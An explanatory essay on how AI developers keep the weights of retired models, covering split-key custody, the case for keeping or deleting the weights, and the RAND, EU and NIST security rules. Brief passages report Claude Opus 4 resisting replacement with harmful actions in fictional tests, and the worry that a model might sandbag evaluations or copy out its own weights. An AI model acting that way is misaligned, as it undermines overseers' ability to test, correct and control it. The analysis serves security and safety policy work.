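Custodians need to know how long to keep checking shares and searching for stray copies. Among the large AI developers, only Anthropic appears to have published an answer. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares the retirement policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and mentions preserved weights only for Anthropic.

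### Promises to keep weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its model weights for at least the company's lifetime. It called the promise a "small and low-cost first step" that keeps open the possibility of offering old models again. The company also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to store the interview with the weights.

Anthropic's archive is growing quickly. The company's *Model deprecations* shows that it retired 19 model versions between November 2024 and August 2026, or about 11 a year. That rate is rough because seven were early versions withdrawn on a single day, but an archive growing at that pace would reach 40 checkpoints in under four years. If every model were as large as Kimi K3, the 19 would take up about 30 terabytes, which is cheap to store.

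According to Anthropic, two partner-run services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, set their own retirement dates. A partner may therefore still be running a model that Anthropic has retired, and until the partner stops, a quorum of key holders protects the model less.

The archive will probably also include Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model whose cyberattack skills stood out in AISI's tests, because the promise covers models in significant internal use as well as public ones. Anthropic marked the model as deprecated in June 2026 but hasn't set a retirement date.

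OpenAI has published no widely known comparable policy. Altman's remark about a "special hard drive" concerned only GPT-4. GPT-4o stayed in the API after it left ChatGPT, but OpenAI plans to remove the remaining API versions on January 14, 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). After that, GPT-4o's weights may exist only in offline copies, if OpenAI keeps them. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether OpenAI puts such weights in cold storage or permanently deletes them.

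Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which refers to customers' access and leaves open whether Google keeps the files. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so copies on other people's machines will survive even if Meta deletes its own. This doesn't apply to any models Meta has kept private.

### Who holds the shares if the company ends

Anthropic's promise lasts as long as the company, which could be sold or fail. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. If another company bought Anthropic, the new owner would employ the custodians and could instruct them to open the archive. If Anthropic went bankrupt, creditors might want to sell the weights, and the custodians might already have left.

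Outside custodians reduce that danger, but the number of shares they hold matters. If they hold only two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme, a bankruptcy that scatters the employees holding the rest makes the weights unreadable. If they hold three, the archive can survive the company, but they could also open it earlier, because Shamir's scheme can't make shares start working only when the company closes.

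A contract has to cover the rest. It should name who receives the encrypted files if the company closes, who then owns the weights, and when the custodians may use their shares. The company can keep the files until it closes, so the outside custodians have nothing to decrypt before then. The arrangement also needs money set aside in advance to pay for storage and replacement custodians after the company is gone.

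Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, propose that an independent nonprofit foundation take charge of retired models. They founded Anima Labs, a research group that opposes retiring models, and report that Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have publicly offered to help create such a foundation. It would let people use the old models, so it would need the decrypted weights and would face the same risks as any company that serves a model. A foundation that held only a key share would be easier to protect, but it should hold just one, because an organization that wants the models running again has a motive to open the archive early.

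### The case for keeping old weights

Anthropic lists four downsides of retiring models: some users lose a model they value, researchers lose access to it, models may behave dangerously to avoid replacement, and models might have interests that retirement harms. Storing the weights helps with some of these much more than others.

Users need the model to be running. Kim searched public code for changes that moved applications off retired models and estimated that 82% were made after the shutdown date. Across all matched changes, before correcting for false matches, the median was 39 days after shutdown. Only 40% of the late changes fixed something that had broken, but many applications evidently still relied on models that had gone offline. Most of that need ends within months, so it is a reason for longer notice or a brief reopening rather than a permanent archive.

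*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, argues that people develop habits and expectations around one model that may not transfer to its replacement. The #keep4o community demanded renewed access in ChatGPT and publication of text-only weights. In *Proposal*, a developer asked Google to release Gemini 2.5 under a license for research and preservation. A locked archive gives these users nothing immediately, but a company that keeps no archive could never meet their requests.

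Instead of splitting the key, a developer could publish the weights, which would leave nothing to steal. But publication is irreversible and would also reveal design details that the developer may still use in newer models.

Research is a stronger reason to keep weights for decades. Anthropic argues that researchers still have much to learn from comparing old models with new ones. Tessera and Janus add that an old model preserves a view of the world from when its training data ended that later training can't recreate. Nobody can know which questions researchers will ask, so the archive has value even if nobody opens it for years.

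Using archived weights for research, however, weakens the protection that a quorum gives. Suppose ten projects a year each need the same model for two weeks, one after another. The weights are then unencrypted for 140 days, or 38% of the year, compared with two days for the archive that engineers open only for rehearsals. A developer could put the one or two most requested models on an isolated research machine and leave the others locked. The quorum would do little to protect those models but would protect the rest as before.

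The last two reasons concern the models themselves. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it took harmful actions when the test left it no other way to prevent replacement. Anthropic hopes that treating retirement more carefully will make such behavior less likely. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom rejects this reasoning, arguing that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a model, it should never have deployed that model.

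Anthropic's most speculative reason, by its own account, is that models may have interests. In its interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral sentiments about its retirement, and Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with its own. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias the answers. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models strongly dislike retirement and newer ones much less. The essay is unfinished, and Starlight wrote it on behalf of Anima Labs, whose founders did not review it, so independent researchers would need to repeat the work before it could count as strong evidence.

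Tessera and Janus would not accept stored weights as a remedy, arguing that a model that could return but never does is in practice permanently retired. If models have interests, though, theft should matter to them too, because a thief could run a stolen copy however he liked. Requiring a quorum of keyholders would then protect the model as well as its owner.

### The case for deleting them

Haggstrom accepts that there is a considerable case for keeping weights, but objects to an unconditional promise to keep them. He thinks pre-release tests can't be relied on to find every dangerous ability, partly because a capable model might deliberately perform badly on them. He imagines a company that discovers after release that its model has an extremely dangerous skill in biological weapons, cyberattacks or improving AI systems, and shuts the model down. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider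 may steal them, or the model or a related one may copy them out. He concludes that the company should not honor the promise in that situation, and should not have made it if the situation is plausible.

Anthropic's published promise to preserve model weights contains no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. A split key partly addresses this problem. The developer can stop serving the model at once, lock the weights, and destroy the key shares later if it decides to delete the model, so it doesn't have to make an irreversible choice during an emergency.

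For the most dangerous models, however, a quorum may not lower the risk enough. In the earlier example, a 3-of-5 scheme had a theft risk of about 1.1% after accounting for a small chance that one break-in would expose every share. If a stolen model could cause $100 billion of damage, a 1.1% risk means an average loss of $1.1 billion. Few archived models would be worth that much to researchers. The figures are invented, but they show why Haggstrom's conclusion can hold even for a well-guarded archive.

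A commenter on his post suggested that researchers study the dangerous model for a limited period in an isolated, offline facility, after which the company would permanently delete it. This seems better than deleting the model immediately or storing it indefinitely, because researchers could learn why the dangerous skill appeared and the weights would be exposed only for a limited time. The company should set the deletion date at the start, because a team still studying the model will always have a reason to postpone it.

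Tessera and Janus argue the opposite for ordinary models, saying that a retired model adds little danger when criminals can download more capable models without restrictions. They are probably right about most of the archive, because old weights lose value quickly, and their argument removes the main reason for deleting those weights. It doesn't apply to a model with a dangerous skill that no open model has matched. A developer can accept both arguments by keeping ordinary models indefinitely and reviewing the few dangerous ones every year.

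### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts protective measures for weights into five levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal organizations and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

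RAND's Level 2 already asks the developer to keep copies of the weights in a small number of central, monitored systems. That rule conflicts slightly with the need for backups in several buildings, but three or four known archives would still satisfy it. It rules out copies on researchers' own machines.

At level 3, the first level to address insider threats, RAND adds multiparty authorization, which requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. A company can meet this requirement with an approval rule.

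RAND's closest measure to an offline archive is at level 5, which calls for a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production, such as those of a retired model or an old checkpoint. Isolation stops remote attackers from reaching the files, and adding a quorum also stops a person with physical access from reading them. Isolating an archive that engineers open twice a year costs far less than isolating a served model, so a developer could adopt this measure long before reaching level 5 elsewhere.

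RAND also lists an "irrecoverable key policy" at level 5. Taken literally, this suits served weights better than archived ones. If a serving machine's key has no spare, a thief can't steal one, and if the key is lost, the developer can load the weights again from another copy. A retired model may have no other copy, so its developer needs a way to recover from losing a key. The extra shares in a 3-of-5 scheme provide that without anybody storing a complete spare key.

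### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta declined.

The code's security commitment lasts until the company either publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them, so a company that keeps a retired model's weights for 30 years would in principle have to protect them the whole time. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights therefore implies that it will also keep securing them.

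But the code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, about 13 months after its release. If open models trailed it by four months, the average lag Epoch AI reports, one had probably overtaken it well before then, and the commitment no longer covered it. Most archived models will become exempt before their retirement date. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a model that trails open ones in general ability but is still ahead in one dangerous skill.

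For models it does cover, the code lists measures that apply to stored copies. It says companies should keep a secure register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which would include backups and expose forgotten ones. They should encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys in a trusted platform module, a tamper-resistant chip attached to a particular computer. They should give access only to authorized people and software, and audit that access at least every six months.

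The list doesn't require several people to act together. The chip is also an awkward place for an archive's only key, because the archive would become unreadable if the computer broke, and one administrator might be able to use the key alone. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose, so a developer could argue that key shares on custodians' smart cards protect an archive better than a chip in one machine.

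### NIST's catalog of controls

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalog of security measures that U.S. federal agencies use to protect their systems. Private companies can adopt it voluntarily, and cloud providers that sell to the government must meet much of it. It doesn't mention model weights specifically, but it covers backups in more detail than RAND or the EU code.

The measures most relevant to an archive are:

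| Measure in the catalog | In NIST's standard sets | What it adds to an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt backups | Moderate- and high-impact systems | Keeps a stolen drive unreadable |
| Test restoring from a sample of backups | High-impact systems | Supports restore rehearsals |
| Keep information available if users lose their keys | High-impact systems | Requires some form of spare key or spare shares |
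| Move selected information to offline storage | None | Takes the files off the network |
| Require two people to approve deleting backups | None | Stops a lone administrator from erasing the archive |
| Require two people to approve other chosen actions | None | Can cover decryption if the organization chooses it |

An organization starts with NIST's set of measures for its kind of system and adds others as it sees fit, so it could meet even the set for high-impact systems while one person could decrypt every backup. The two-person rule specific to backups in NIST's catalog covers deletion, which a split key doesn't prevent, so the rule and a split key would complement each other.

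NIST mentions escrow, in which somebody keeps a copy of the key, as a common way to comply with the measure on lost keys. In an archive with a quorum, a person or company that holds the complete escrow copy can open the archive alone, which reduces the real threshold to one. Spare shares also protect against lost keys, without that risk.

NIST also advises organizations to rotate two-person duties to make collusion harder, and to consider whether waiting for a second person would be dangerous in an emergency. Rotation suits an approval rule better than a split key, whose shares must be refreshed each time a custodian changes. Rotating an archive's custodians every few months would probably increase the risk of mistakes more than it reduced the risk of collusion.

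### What developers publish about their own security

In a 2023 post, Anthropic wrote that companies must secure advanced models far beyond the usual standard for commercial technology, and recommended two-person control over the systems that develop and run them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company announced that it would require two people to authorize access to model weights and limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Anthropic didn't say whether the same rules covered backups.

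OpenAI described a similar arrangement in a 2024 post about its research systems, in which access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security in line with particular RAND levels, with higher levels as models acquire more dangerous abilities. How well the framework covers backups therefore depends largely on how well RAND's levels cover them.

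These arrangements appear to be approval rules, with the weakness that the storage system still holds a working key.

The most recent announcement concerns live systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. As live systems become harder to break into, the archive accounts for more of the remaining risk.

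| Document | Covers backups or other unserved copies? | Requires several people? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 2 | Yes, by limiting where copies may be | No |
| RAND, level 3 | Through the limits set at level 2 | Yes, for sensitive access |
| RAND, level 5 | Yes, with an isolated network for weights not in production | Yes, as at level 3 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, through the register of every location | No |
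| NIST's catalog | Yes, in detail | Only if the organization adds it |
| Anthropic's 2025 measures | Not stated | Yes, two people for access to weights |
| OpenAI's 2024 description | Research storage only | Yes, for access to weights |

An approval rule would satisfy every entry in the last column, so a developer could follow all of these documents without giving anyone a share of a key.

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it splits the keys to archived weights, though some may do so privately. Security teams have good reason to keep such details private, since the attackers who breached LastPass chose their target after learning that only four engineers held the keys. A developer could still publish its threshold and the results of its rehearsals without naming the custodians. ICANN discloses more than that about its root key.
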